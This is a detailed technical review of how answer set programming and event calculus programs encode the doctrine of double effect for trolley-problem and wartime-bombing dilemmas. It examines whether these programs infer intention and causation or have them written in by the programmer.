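# Event calculus and answer set programming encodings of double-effect reasoning

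## The doctrine of double effect and the logic used to encode it

The doctrine of double effect is a principle of moral philosophy about acts that do both good and harm. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes perform such an act while foreseeing the harm, provided that the person does not intend the harm and the harm is not the means to the good. Since 2015, a group at LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, has written logic programs that apply the doctrine to small, fully specified dilemmas. Each program simulates what happens, traces which events caused or prevented others, and then classifies the agent's action as permitted or forbidden.

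### The four conditions

The idea goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that one act can have two effects of which the agent intends only one. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave it new prominence in a 1967 paper on abortion, the same paper that introduced the trolley problem. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, set the doctrine out as four conditions. An action with a good and a bad effect must meet every one of them:

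1. *Nature of the act.* The action itself is morally good or indifferent.
2. *Means-end.* The good effect does not come about by means of the bad effect.
3. *Right intention.* The agent intends only the good effect, and the bad one is an unintended side effect.
4. *Proportionality.* The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad one.

If the doctrine had only the fourth condition, it would be a form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. The other three conditions allow it to forbid an act whose results are good on balance.

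The second and third conditions are similar, but an act can meet one and fail the other. Suppose someone diverts a runaway train to save five people, and is glad to do it because an old enemy is standing on the other track. The enemy's death does not help save the five, so the act meets the means-end condition. But the agent wants the enemy to die, so the act fails the right-intention condition. Berreby and colleagues nevertheless encode the two conditions as one, reasoning that using an event as a means amounts to intending it.

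The wording of the fourth condition varies between papers. In 2015 the good had to be "at least equivalent" to the bad. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) instead requires a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect. A programmer can encode the first version more or less directly as a comparison of two numbers. Before a program can apply the second, someone has to decide what makes a reason grave.

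### Switch and push

The 2015 paper applies the doctrine to two versions of the trolley problem. In *switch*, a train is heading for five workmen and will kill them if the agent does nothing. The agent can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person walking there. In *push*, there is no switch, but an onlooker is standing on a bridge over the track. The agent knows that a push will put the onlooker in front of the train. The collision will kill the onlooker and stop the train, saving the five.

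In the studies that Berreby and colleagues cite, respondents tend to accept the switch and reject the push, even though one person dies and five live in both stories. Anyone who only counted deaths would treat the two alike.

The doctrine separates the cases by the position of the death. On the side track the death contributes nothing to the rescue: if the walker jumped clear, the five would still survive, because the train has left their track. The death is a side effect. On the bridge, the collision that kills the onlooker is also what stops the train, and without it the five die. There the harm is a means. Gauvain Bourgne, one of the three authors, later reduced the contrast to two lines in the slides of an invited talk, Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*:

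```
switch -> kill(1)   &   switch -> save(5)
push   -> kill(1)  ->   save(5)
```

The first line is a fork and the second is a chain. A program that could derive these shapes from a description of the trains and tracks would have the information to check the second condition without anyone labelling an event as a "means".

The treatment of the first condition is more surprising, because push passes it. Berreby and colleagues argue that this condition concerns only the intrinsic nature of the act. They grant that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but argue that pushing in itself is not, whereas stealing and lying are. This distinction is thin, because if the program encodes the act as "pushing a person off a bridge", the first condition can forbid it before anyone examines a cause.

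The respondents' answers support the two verdicts better than they support the doctrine, because Kant's ban on treating people merely as means, on an ordinary reading, would also yield those verdicts in the switch and push cases.

### Answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a kind of logic programming in which the programmer writes a problem as rules, and a general-purpose solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Those sets are the answer sets. The order of the lines makes no difference, and none of them is an instruction to do something next. A toy program, far cruder than anything the LIP6 group wrote, contains most of the notation:

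```
on_main(five).                            % a fact
{ pull }.                                 % a choice rule
dies(five) :- on_main(five), not pull.    % a rule with "not"
dies(one)  :- pull.                       % a plain rule
:- dies(five).                            % an integrity constraint
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line is unconditionally true. The braces in the second line let the solver include or omit `pull`. In the third line, `not` is negation as failure, so `not pull` is true when the program cannot derive `pull`. The last line has no conclusion to the left of `:-`, which makes it a constraint that eliminates every candidate in which its right-hand side is true.

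Without the constraint the program has two answer sets:

```
{ on_main(five), dies(five) }
{ on_main(five), pull, dies(one) }
```

The constraint removes the first, and the solver returns the second, in which the agent pulls the lever.

The formal definition, by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, tests whether a guessed set of facts is an answer set. The test deletes each rule whose `not` part the guess contradicts, then removes the `not` parts from the remaining rules. A choice rule supports whichever of its facts the guess includes. For a program like this one, the remaining rules have a single smallest set of facts that satisfies them. The guess is an answer set if it is identical to that set.

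An answer set contains exactly the atoms that the rules produce, so these two guesses fail the test even without the constraint. The guess `{on_main(five)}` omits `pull`, so the third line stays and produces `dies(five)`, which is missing from the guess. The guess `{on_main(five), pull, dies(one), dies(five)}` includes `pull`, which removes the third line, so no remaining rule produces `dies(five)`.

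ASP also has a stronger form of negation, written `¬`. *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia 2007) distinguishes this classical negation from negation as failure, written `not`. A program needs positive grounds for concluding that an action is harmless to derive `¬harmful(a)`, but `not harmful(a)` holds whenever the program cannot derive `harmful(a)`. The difference matters in a moral program because, with `not`, a harm that the programmer forgot to encode is treated the same as one that does not exist.

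The 2015 trolley program selects its action the same way the toy example does. A choice rule makes the agent perform exactly one of push and switch, and a constraint rejects any answer set that contains an impermissible action. Berreby and colleagues concede that they did not strictly need ASP for this, because other logic programming tools could handle their program. It is mostly stratified, and in a stratified program no predicate depends on itself through negation. They chose ASP to allow for later extensions, especially plans with several actions.

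### The event calculus

The toy program is flawed because its fourth line makes death a direct result of pulling the lever. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) object to this shortcut in earlier work on machine ethics. When death is a built-in effect of an action, the action counts as intrinsically bad, much like shooting someone, so the doctrine's first condition would forbid pulling the lever.

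They also object to comparing the world before and after the action and attributing every difference to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the train diverts, this method would attribute the killing to whoever is at the switch. Instead, they have the lever affect only the train's movement, and any deaths follow from where the train goes, which requires a logic that represents time.

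Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced such a logic, the event calculus, in 1986, and its first applications were in databases. It describes the world with events, which occur at particular times, and fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as where the train is. Events start fluents and end them. A lamp is enough to show the mechanism. The rules here are a simplified form of the LIP6 group's, in which `F` is any fluent written without `neg`, `E` any event and `T` any point in time:

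```
effect(turn_on,  lit).
effect(turn_off, neg(lit)).
occurs(turn_on,  1).
occurs(turn_off, 4).

holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T).
clipped(F,T) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,neg(F)).
```

Someone turns the lamp on at time 1, so by the first rule `lit` holds at time 2. By the second rule, it still holds at 3 and 4. Someone turns the lamp off at 4. By the third rule, this event clips the fluent, so the second rule no longer applies and `lit` does not hold at 5.

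The top two lines are effect facts, which are written by hand and state what an event changes. Their counterparts, precondition facts, list what must hold for an event to occur. The program infers that the lamp is still burning at time 3, without a hand-written fact saying so, because it cannot derive that anything has put the lamp out. The persistence of conditions like this one therefore depends on negation as failure.

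The LIP6 group extended this scheme by distinguishing actions from automatic events. An action occurs when its preconditions hold and an agent performs it. An automatic event needs no agent and occurs whenever its preconditions hold, unless an event with priority preempts it. For example, throwing the switch is an action, while the train's movement along the track and its collision with anyone standing there are automatic events. A single initial choice can therefore lead, through automatic events, to a death several steps later.

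The choice of the event calculus also had a philosophical motive. Much recent work on causation uses structural causal models, which represent causes and effects as variables linked by equations. Berreby and colleagues argue, drawing on work by Mark Hopkins and Judea Pearl, that these models cannot represent the difference between a standing condition and a change, or between an action and an omission. The event calculus separates fluents, which hold, from events, which occur, so it includes the first distinction by design and can easily express the second. Both distinctions matter for assigning responsibility.

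### Conclusions that a new fact can overturn

In classical logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call a system non-monotonic when it can. The stock example, which Berreby and colleagues use too, is the bird that turns out to be a penguin. In ASP it takes one rule:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

Given `bird(tweety)`, the program derives `flies(tweety)`. Add `penguin(tweety)` and the conclusion disappears, although nobody has deleted anything.

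The group argues for such a logic because moral judgement behaves in this way. People condemn a theft, then revise the judgement when they learn of extenuating circumstances, indirect consequences, or the options the thief had. Berreby and colleagues see the same pattern in the doctrine itself, where actions with bad consequences are forbidden by default and the doctrine identifies the exceptions. The rules they published in 2017 reverse this default without comment. An action is permissible under the doctrine unless the program derives a violation of one of the doctrine's conditions, so a missing fact tends to result in permission.

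Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had already used ASP for moral defaults in his 2007 paper on lying. In its example, a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and the truth will get the friend killed. Kant held that you must not lie even then. Benjamin Constant replied that you owe the truth only to those who deserve it. Ganascia wrote a program for each view and a third based on Aristotle, in which the agent picks the action whose worst consequence is least bad.

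When lying and murder are both marked as bad, the Aristotelian program does not settle whether to lie, since half of its answer sets contain the truth and half contain the lie. To obtain only the lie, Ganascia has to add a fact that makes lying preferable to murder, and he admits that this preference enters "without any justification". The Kantian program accepts only maxims that everyone could adopt. Nobody could trust anybody in a society that recognised a right to lie, so the program selects telling the truth, which leads to the friend's murder.

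Constant's program has the same structure as the penguin example. Its default is to tell the truth, with an exception for a hearer who does not deserve it, and its only solution is to lie. Ganascia points out that the program reaches this result without explicitly ranking lies above denunciations. The printed rules suggest why no ranking is needed, though he does not say so. The exception tests whether the consequence of telling the truth is worse than a lie, and no rule makes the reverse comparison. The program still contains the preference, but in the form of a rule instead of a fact, which makes it harder to spot.

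Ganascia also had practical reasons for using ASP. Solvers for the older non-monotonic logics were mostly very inefficient. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, suited moral systems built on laws but not those built on consequences, and he wanted one language for both. The doctrine of double effect needs such a language because three of its four conditions restrict how a good result may come about and the fourth requires weighing results.

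### The LIP6 line of work

Ethicaa, a French research project on ethics and autonomous agents with LIP6 among its partners, followed the lying programs. In *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2014) complained that most existing work offered recommendations or hard-wired principles, and planned to study conflicts such as that of a driverless car with another vehicle speeding towards it. The 2015 paper then combined the event calculus, an account of causation and the doctrine in one program. In 2017 Berreby and colleagues, working under an Ethicaa grant, divided the design into models of action, causation, the Good and the Right, and applied eight ethical principles, including the doctrine, to one medical dilemma. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) added omissions, plans of several actions and four kinds of causal relation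 in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) named the design ACE, for action, causality and ethics. Sarmiento and colleagues, in work from 2022 that they revised in 2023, rebuilt its causal layer on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. They also proved that their ASP translation of the definition is sound and complete, so it derives all and only the causal relations the definition allows.

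From the start, and again in 2017, the group said it aimed to "displace the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program". It objected that in earlier systems, the moral answer was entered by hand and then presented as a result. Bourgne's talk helps us judge the group's own work by this standard, because it separates what the ACE framework infers from what a person writes for each case. The program infers the sequence of events, the causal trace (its list of which events caused or prevented which others) and the verdict. A person writes the initial situation, the effect and precondition facts, the actions to simulate, and the labels, which are facts that give something moral significance, such as a right or a value.

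The doctrine depends on intention, which has no clear place in that division. Berreby and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their framework handled intention "only implicitly". So when one of these programs classifies a death as a means and not a side effect, how much of that result did it infer, and how much had the programmer encoded beforehand?

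## An earlier program in which the programmer states the intention

In the program that Berreby and colleagues single out for criticism, the programmer writes down whether a killing is intentional. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), encoded six versions of the trolley problem and ran them on a system called ACORDA. They used a short statement of the doctrine by the cognitive scientist Marc Hauser. In his version, harming someone is permissible as a foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good, but not as an intended means to that good. It has no separate condition on the nature of the act.

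### Prospective logic

Prospective logic programming is a way of writing an agent that predicts the results of each available action before choosing one. The program lists the actions as hypotheses, called abducibles, which it may assume without proof. It assumes each action in turn and derives what follows, which gives one stable model (another name for an answer set) per action. Constraints then discard some of the models, and a ranking step compares the outcomes of the rest. In the trolley programs, a constraint bans intended harm and the ranking favors the greater good, so the program discards banned actions before it compares numbers of deaths.

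One option, `watching`, is the same in every case and ends with five deaths. The main rules for the other option in the switch case are below, with a few names simplified and the conditions in a different order, which does not affect the result. The arrow `<-` means "if", like the `:-` of ASP:

```
human(john).
side_track(john).
train_diverted <- agent_throws_switch.
kill(1) <- train_diverted, side_track(X), human(X).
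end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- kill(N), train_diverted.
```

In the model where the agent throws the switch, the train changes track and John dies, because he is a human on the side track. The last rule then produces the ending: the five men are saved, and one person dies in a killing that is not intentional, which is what `ni_kill` stands for. (Berreby and colleagues spell it `niKill`.)

In the push case John stands on the footbridge, and the program allows for a rock next to him. Simplified in the same way, the rules are:

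```
on_track(X)   <- agent_shoves(X).
stop_train(X) <- heavy(X), on_track(X).
kill(1) <- on_track(X), human(X).
kill(0) <- on_track(X), inanimate(X).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- stop_train(X), kill(N), inanimate(X).
end(save_men, i_kill(N))  <- stop_train(X), kill(N), human(X).
```

If the heavy thing that stops the train is a rock, the ending contains `ni_kill`. If it is a human being, the ending contains `i_kill`, for an intentional killing. Two more rules ban that ending:

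```
intentional_killing <- end(save_men, i_kill(Y)).
falsum <- intentional_killing.
```

`falsum` is a contradiction, so the solver rejects any model that contains it. In the switch case, neither model contains it, and the ranking eliminates `watching` because it leads to five deaths instead of one. In the bridge case, the constraint eliminates the model in which the agent shoves John. That leaves `watching`, unless the rock is also there, in which case the program selects the model in which the agent shoves the rock.

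### Exchanging the two labels

Swapping `ni_kill` and `i_kill` in the rules that produce the endings, without changing the constraint or the ranking, would reverse both verdicts, even though the tracks, the people and the number of deaths stay the same. Pereira and Saptawijaya report no such run, but the result follows from the printed rules. Throwing the switch would end in `i_kill(1)`, so the constraint would delete it and the agent would watch five people die. Shoving John would end in `ni_kill(1)`, pass the constraint, and be chosen over `watching` because one person dies instead of five.

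In the version with the rock, shoving the rock kills nobody, but after the exchange its ending is `i_kill(0)`. The constraint applies to any number, including zero, so the program rejects shoving the rock as an intentional killing and selects shoving John instead.

### What Berreby and colleagues object to

Berreby and colleagues argue that these labels put the moral requirement into the description of the situation. The programmer tells the program whether the outcome fits the doctrine, so the program does not reason about what makes a killing intentional. The exchange of labels supports their argument.

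They also object that every new case needs a new program, even if the case shares most of its features with an earlier one. They call this redundant and say it can cause inconsistency, because the conditions `human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)` don't show that the killing is intentional, and another programmer could give the same conditions the opposite label.

This objection is only partly fair. The journal version of *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2009) includes the code for all six cases, and five of them use the same pair of ending rules. These rules assign the label `i_kill` if a human stops or slows the trolley and `ni_kill` if an object does. The table gives the result for each case when no rock is available as a substitute for the man.

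| Case | What saves the five | Label | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander (the switch case) | The trolley leaves their track | `ni_kill` | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge (the push case) | The man's body stops the trolley | `i_kill` | Watch |
| Loop track: the side track leads back to the five | The man's body slows the trolley | `i_kill` | Watch |
| Man-in-front: a man stands before a heavy object on the side track | The object slows the trolley | `ni_kill` | Throw the switch |
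| Drop man: a switch drops a man from a bridge | The man's body stops the trolley | `i_kill` | Watch |
| Collapse bridge: a switch brings down a bridge with a man on it | The bridge stops the trolley | `ni_kill` | Throw the switch |

The shared pair of rules amounts to a crude definition of a means, and it makes the nontrivial distinction between the loop track and man-in-front cases. All six choices match the majority judgements that the legal scholar John Mikhail reported. The match on the loop track is uncertain, however, because Pereira and Saptawijaya later cite another study in which 56% of respondents accepted diverting the trolley in that case.

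The crude definition also depends on how the programmer records where people are. In man-in-front, the story places the man, Jack, on the side track, but the printed facts list only the rock as `on_side` and record Jack as `in_front_of` it. If the programmer also wrote `on_side(jack)` and `heavy(jack)`, the rules would derive a second ending, with `i_kill`, and the program would forbid throwing the switch. The paper does not report this result, which again follows from the printed rules.

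Saptawijaya and Pereira largely concede the need for separate programs. In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, they write that they modelled each case individually and that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules of the case. One variant, in which either John or a rock may be on the bridge but not both, even needed its own ranking. Under the printed rules, the usual ranking deletes every model in which the agent watches, because shoving the rock kills nobody. That includes the model in which only John is on the bridge and watching is the only permitted choice. They replaced the usual ranking with one that deletes only the model in which the agent lets five people die with a rock within reach.

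Berreby and colleagues also complain that the program has no account of causality. They say it states the link between an action and its consequences instead of inferring it, and so offers no basis for discussing responsibility. This goes too far for the harm, because John's death follows from throwing the switch by two rules. They are right about the rescue, since `save_men` appears only inside the ending and no rule explains why the men survive.

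Worse, the rule for that ending requires `kill(N)`. If John has walked away and the programmer deletes `side_track(john)`, throwing the switch kills nobody, so the rule produces no ending. Another constraint, `falsum <- not observed_end`, discards every model without an ending. Under the printed rules, the agent therefore lets five people die even though the side track is empty. A programmer could repair this with a `kill(0)` rule like the one for the rock. As printed, however, the switch program makes a death necessary for the rescue, although the doctrine requires the opposite in this case.

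Pereira and Saptawijaya said their ultimate goal was a general framework for modelling morality, but Berreby and colleagues conclude that the program falls short of it. They add that it cannot reveal the assumptions of an ethical theory or generate new dilemmas to test one. Their alternative keeps ethics out of the description of the world and replaces the label with a rule that uses the causal trace.

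### The counterfactual test

By the time the LIP6 critique appeared, Pereira and Saptawijaya had found another way to separate means from side effects. *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015), a summary dated two months earlier, contains it, but the critique discusses only their prospective logic program. Under this test, if the goal would have failed without the harm, the harm is a means and the action is impermissible. If the goal would have come about anyway, the harm is a side effect.

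Pereira and Saptawijaya (2017), in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, apply the test to two wartime cases from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, which also ends the war, and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. With the abbreviations written out, the rules are:

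```
% terror bombing
war_ends               <- enemy_terrorised.
enemy_terrorised       <- civilians_killed.
civilians_killed       <- civilian_target_bombed.
civilian_target_bombed <- terror_bombing.

% tactical bombing
war_ends               <- military_target_bombed.
military_target_bombed <- tactical_bombing.
civilians_killed       <- tactical_bombing.
```

The procedure follows three steps that Judea Pearl devised for causal models, without his probabilities. For terror bombing it runs as follows:

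1. *Abduction.* The program starts from what happened, `civilians_killed` and `war_ends`, and looks for a hypothesis that explains both. The only one is `terror_bombing`, which it adds as a fact.
2. *Action.* It adds the condition `not make_not(civilians_killed)` to the rule that produces the deaths, and then asserts `make_not(civilians_killed)`. The bombing still takes place, but the deaths no longer follow from it.
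3. *Prediction.* It derives the consequences again. Without deaths there is no terror, and without terror the war does not end.

The deaths are therefore a means, and terror bombing is impermissible. When the program blocks the deaths in the tactical case, `military_target_bombed` still holds and the war still ends, so the deaths are a side effect and the bombing is permissible. Neither program contains a label for intention.

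The improvement is clearest in an example by Saptawijaya and Pereira in which one set of rules covers two trolley cases. On a foggy day an agent diverts a trolley onto a side track where a heavy man is standing. The track loops back to the five, but the agent cannot see that and takes it to be straight. With simpler names, the rules that matter are:

```
five_saved <- track(straight), trolley_diverted.
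five_saved <- track(loop), trolley_hits(Y), heavy_enough(Y).
track(straight) <- foggy.
track(loop)     <- not foggy.
```

While `foggy` holds, the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns away, so blocking the collision makes no difference and the test permits the action. When `foggy` no longer holds, the five can be saved only through the second rule, which requires the collision, so the test forbids the action. As in the 2007 program, changing one fact reverses the verdict. In that program the fact was the name of the verdict, whereas here it concerns what the agent knows of the track.

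### How far the test answers the objections

The test removes the intention label, but a person still has to declare the goal, mark the harm as morally wrong and choose which counterfactual to ask, and that last choice can decide the result. In another of the 2017 examples, two allied countries bomb civilians together, and the killings by either one would be enough to terrorise the enemy. Pereira and Saptawijaya ask what would have happened if neither country had killed civilians, and the bombing fails the test. By their rules, it would pass if they asked about one country alone, because the other country's killings would still have ended the war.

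The same difficulty seems to have led Saptawijaya and Pereira into a mistake in a sequel to the foggy example. The man on the track is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart into its path, unaware that a fat man is inside. They report that the five would not have been saved if the trolley had not hit the fat man. But their printed rules also make the cart heavy enough to stop the trolley, and the cart is still there when the program blocks the collision with the man. When the rules are worked through by hand, the five are still saved, and the collision with the man counts as a side effect.

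The verdict also depends on how the programmer writes the causal rules. The programmer no longer states the intention, but can still determine it by choosing what causes each effect. If `enemy_terrorised` followed from `civilian_target_bombed`, on the theory that the raid itself frightens the enemy, blocking the deaths would leave the terror in place, and the test would permit terror bombing. The 2007 switch rules would lead to the opposite error. Because their ending requires `kill(N)`, the test would class John's death as a means and forbid throwing the switch. Neither result is in the papers, but both follow from the printed rules.

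Such a program can be used to compare ethical theories, despite the complaint that it cannot. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which still forbids an act done *in order that* a harm occurs but permits one done *because* it will occur. It permits diverting the trolley onto a loop track where a man is already standing, and forbids pushing a man onto an empty loop. In 2009 Pereira and Saptawijaya separated these cases with two more labels, `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting`, and banned the second. In 2017 they instead asked a second counterfactual question, whether the trolley would still have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. On the original loop track it would, so triple effect permits the diversion, although double effect forbids it. Both doctrines forbid the push. The program thus shows where the two doctrines disagree, although Pereira and Saptawijaya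 say in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* that they are not defending either.

The objection about separate programs still partly applies. The three-step procedure is general, but terror bombing, tactical bombing and the two loop cases each have their own short list of rules. Those rules also state large causal claims outright, such as that terror ends the war. The LIP6 programs also contain hand-written causal facts, but each fact covers a much smaller step, such as a train moving to the next section of track.

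## Simulating the dilemma and tracing its causes

In the 2015 trolley program, Berreby and colleagues divide each track into numbered sections, and the train moves one section per time step. In the initial fluents, the train is on section 0 of the main track, the five workmen are on section 4, a walker is on section 3 of the side track, the onlooker is on the bridge, and everyone is alive. The section numbers are arbitrary. Switch and push are both available actions in the same world, so a single description covers both cases, for which Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote separate sets of rules.

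### The hand-written facts

The program has two actions, `switch` and `push`, and two automatic events, the train's movement (`run`) and its collisions (`crash`). The table lists all their precondition and effect facts, where `B` is any section of track and `G` is any group of people. The names are simplified here because those in the printed code are slightly inconsistent.

| Event | What must hold | What it starts | What it ends |
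|---|---|---|---|
| `switch` | The train is on `main(0)` | The train is on `side(0)` | The train is on `main(0)` |
| `push(G,B)` | `G` is on the bridge | `G` is on `B` | Nothing |
| `run(B)` | The train is on `B` | The train is on the next section of the same track | Nothing |
| `crash(G,B)` | The train and `G` are both on `B` | Nothing | The train is on `B`; `G` is alive |

Only `crash` affects anyone's life, so neither action kills anybody directly.

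Two more hand-written facts control the train. One makes its position non-inertial, which means that the fluent lasts for a single time step instead of persisting until an event ends it. Without this fact the train would remain on every section it had already passed, because `run` ends nothing. The other fact gives `crash` priority over `run`. When the train reaches a section where somebody is standing, the preconditions of both events hold, and these rules decide between them:

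```
overtaken(E1,T) :- possible(E1,T), possible(E2,T), priority(E2,E1).
occurs(E,T)     :- automatic(E), possible(E,T), not overtaken(E,T).
```

An event is possible when all its preconditions are met. The collision has priority over the train's movement, so only the collision occurs and the train goes no further.

### Two runs of the program

The paper's appendix contains the solver's output for both actions. A constraint in the program normally discards the push as impermissible, so Berreby and colleagues disabled that constraint to obtain the push's trace.

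| Time | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent throws the switch, which puts the train on `side(0)`. The train also moves to `main(1)`. | The agent pushes the onlooker onto `main(2)`. The train moves to `main(1)`. |
| 1 | The train moves to `side(1)`. | The train moves to `main(2)`. |
| 2 | The train moves to `side(2)`. | The train hits the onlooker. |
| 3 | The train moves to `side(3)`. | Nothing happens. |
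| 4 | The train hits the walker. | Nothing happens. |

The choice rule forces exactly one of the two actions, so the program has no run in which the agent does nothing. The collision with the five workmen, which both actions are meant to prevent, does not occur in either trace. If the program allowed inaction, its rules would put that collision at time 4.

At the start of the switch run, the switch and the train's ordinary movement both require a train on `main(0)`. Neither has priority over the other, so both occur, and at time 1 the train is on both tracks. The published trace then lists the next movement along the main track as overtaken, which removes the duplicate. But the only priority fact in the paper is for collisions, and there is no collision at time 1. The code that produced the trace presumably contained another fact, perhaps one giving priority to movement on the side track.

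Without this fact, the printed rules would let the duplicate train continue along the main track and kill the five workmen at time 4, so throwing the switch would save nobody. The other train killed the walker in the same way.

Giving `switch` priority over `run` would repair this but break the simulation of the push case. Under the 2015 rules, an action is possible whenever its preconditions hold, even if nobody performs it. The unused switch would therefore keep the train from leaving `main(0)`, and one step later the train would no longer have a position. The group's 2018 rules avoid this by counting an action as possible only if an agent performs it.

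### From the action to a death

The traces list what occurred, and three further rules connect those events. In simplified form they are:

```
consequence(E,F) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), holds(F,T+1).
consequence(F,E) :- holds(F,T), precondition(F,E), occurs(E,T).
consequence(X,Z) :- consequence(X,Y), consequence(Y,Z).
```

A fluent is a consequence of an event that made it true. An event is a consequence of the fluents it needed. The last rule joins these links into chains, and for the two actions the chains are:

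```
switch -> on(train, side(0)) -> run(side(0))
       -> on(train, side(1)) -> run(side(1))
       -> on(train, side(2)) -> run(side(2))
       -> on(train, side(3)) -> crash(walker, side(3))
       -> neg(alive(walker))

push   -> on(onlooker, main(2)) -> crash(onlooker, main(2))
       -> neg(alive(onlooker))
```

A second chain leads from the train's movement along the main track to the onlooker's death. The rules do not rank causes, and a precondition counts as a cause however long it has held, so the walker's presence on the side track is as much a cause of the collision there as the train's arrival. This matters little in the trolley program, because the moral rules follow only the chains that begin with the agent's action.

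An event also counts as a cause if it actually made the fluent true, even if something else would have done so otherwise. Sarmiento and colleagues later listed the 2015 and 2017 programs among the few in the field with any mechanism for finding causal relations, but they criticised the field as a whole for avoiding cases where a harm has more than one sufficient cause.

The 2015 links have no times attached, so in a longer story the rules can make an event a consequence of something that happened after it. Suppose Ann turns on a lamp, Ben takes a photograph by its light, somebody turns the lamp off, and Carla turns it on again. Carla's action makes `lit` true, and `lit` was a precondition of the photograph, so the rules make the photograph a consequence of her action. The problem does not arise in the trolley program because the train is never on the same section twice.

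In 2017 Berreby and colleagues added times to the links and required each link in a chain to start later than the one before. This prevents backward causes, but the rules still do not require a fluent to have held continuously. If Ben takes his photograph after Carla has turned the lamp back on, Ann's action counts as a cause as well as Carla's. The papers do not discuss either version of the lamp story, but the results follow from the printed rules.

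### Tracing a rescue

A rescue is harder to trace than a death, because the program has to explain why something did not happen. Under the 2015 definition, one event prevents another if:

1. it ends a fluent that the other event needs, either directly or through earlier steps;
2. the other event's remaining preconditions hold; and
3. the other event never occurs.

In the push run, the collision with the onlooker ends the fluent `on(train, main(2))`, but the workmen are two sections further on. To connect this collision to the workmen, the program needs links from a train on `main(2)` to a train on `main(3)`, then to a train on `main(4)`, and finally to the collision there. None of those steps occurs, so the `consequence` rules cannot supply the links.

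Berreby and colleagues therefore add a second relation, which leaves out the requirement that anything actually occurs or holds. The first three rules below define it, under the name `hyp` for "hypothetical consequence", and the other three define prevention with its help:

```
hyp(E,F) :- effect(E,F).
hyp(F,E) :- precondition(F,E).
hyp(X,Z) :- hyp(X,Y), hyp(Y,Z).

removes(E,F)    :- terminates(E,F,T).
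removes(E,F2)   :- terminates(E,F1,T), hyp(F1,F2).
prevents(E1,E2) :- removes(E1,F), precondition(F,E2),
                   not unready(E1,E2), not happens(E2).
```

The names are simpler than in the paper. `unready(E1,E2)` is true if `E2` lacks some other precondition that `E1` did not remove, and `happens(E2)` is true if `E2` occurs at any time. Berreby and colleagues decided against simulating the dilemma with and without the action and comparing the results, because this required processing the separate answer sets after the solver had produced them.

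Throwing the switch ends `on(train, main(0))`. Hypothetical links lead from that fluent along the main track to `on(train, main(4))`, which is required for the collision with the workmen. The workmen are on that section throughout, and the collision never occurs in the published trace, so throwing the switch prevents it. The train does not reach `main(2)` either, but throwing the switch does not prevent a collision with the onlooker there, because the onlooker is still on the bridge.

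The push ends no fluent, so it prevents nothing by itself. The collision that it causes ends `on(train, main(2))`, and this collision is what prevents the one with the workmen. With `-|` for "prevents", the two runs look like this:

```
switch -> crash(walker)      &   switch          -| crash(five)
push   -> crash(onlooker)    &   crash(onlooker) -| crash(five)
```

These are the fork and the chain from Bourgne's slides, with the rescue now written as a prevented collision. The program derives both structures without any fact labelling something as a means or as intended. The collision with the walker prevents nothing that matters, because no hypothetical link leads from the side track to the workmen.

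Adding one effect fact, that a train leaving `side(3)` arrives at `main(4)`, would change this by turning the side track into a loop. The collision with the walker would then prevent the one with the workmen, putting it in the same causal position as the collision with the onlooker. The 2015 paper does not include a loop case, but its rules would handle one much as the 2007 program did, except that the programmer would only be describing the track.

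### Where the trace depends on how the facts are written

The program encodes the train's stop twice. In the simulation, the train stops because `crash` has priority over `run`. The causal trace instead uses an effect fact under which a collision ends the train's position. This fact doesn't affect the simulation, because the position lapses after one step anyway.

If a programmer deleted the effect fact, the push run would contain the same events, and the onlooker would still die and the five would still live. But the program could no longer derive that the collision prevented anything, so nothing would show that it was a means to the rescue. Two descriptions can therefore give the same deaths and survivors but differ on whether a death was a means. If the programmer deleted the priority fact instead, the train would hit the onlooker, carry on and kill the five as well. Berreby and colleagues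 report neither experiment.

The rule for prevention can also apply when there was no danger. Berreby and colleagues require the other preconditions to hold to ensure that the prevented event would otherwise have happened. However, the rule covers only that event's own preconditions, not those of the steps leading to it. Suppose the train can leave `main(3)` only if the rail is intact, and the programmer records that the rail is missing. The train could never have reached the workmen, but the hypothetical links still pass through `main(3)`, so the program would derive that the switch saved the workmen.

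The 2015 rule has a similar problem with time, because it does not count a prevention if another precondition is missing at any point in the simulation. Suppose the workmen stepped onto the track at time 2. The train would hit them at time 4 unless someone threw the switch, but the rule would not count throwing it as saving them, because they were not on the track at time 0.

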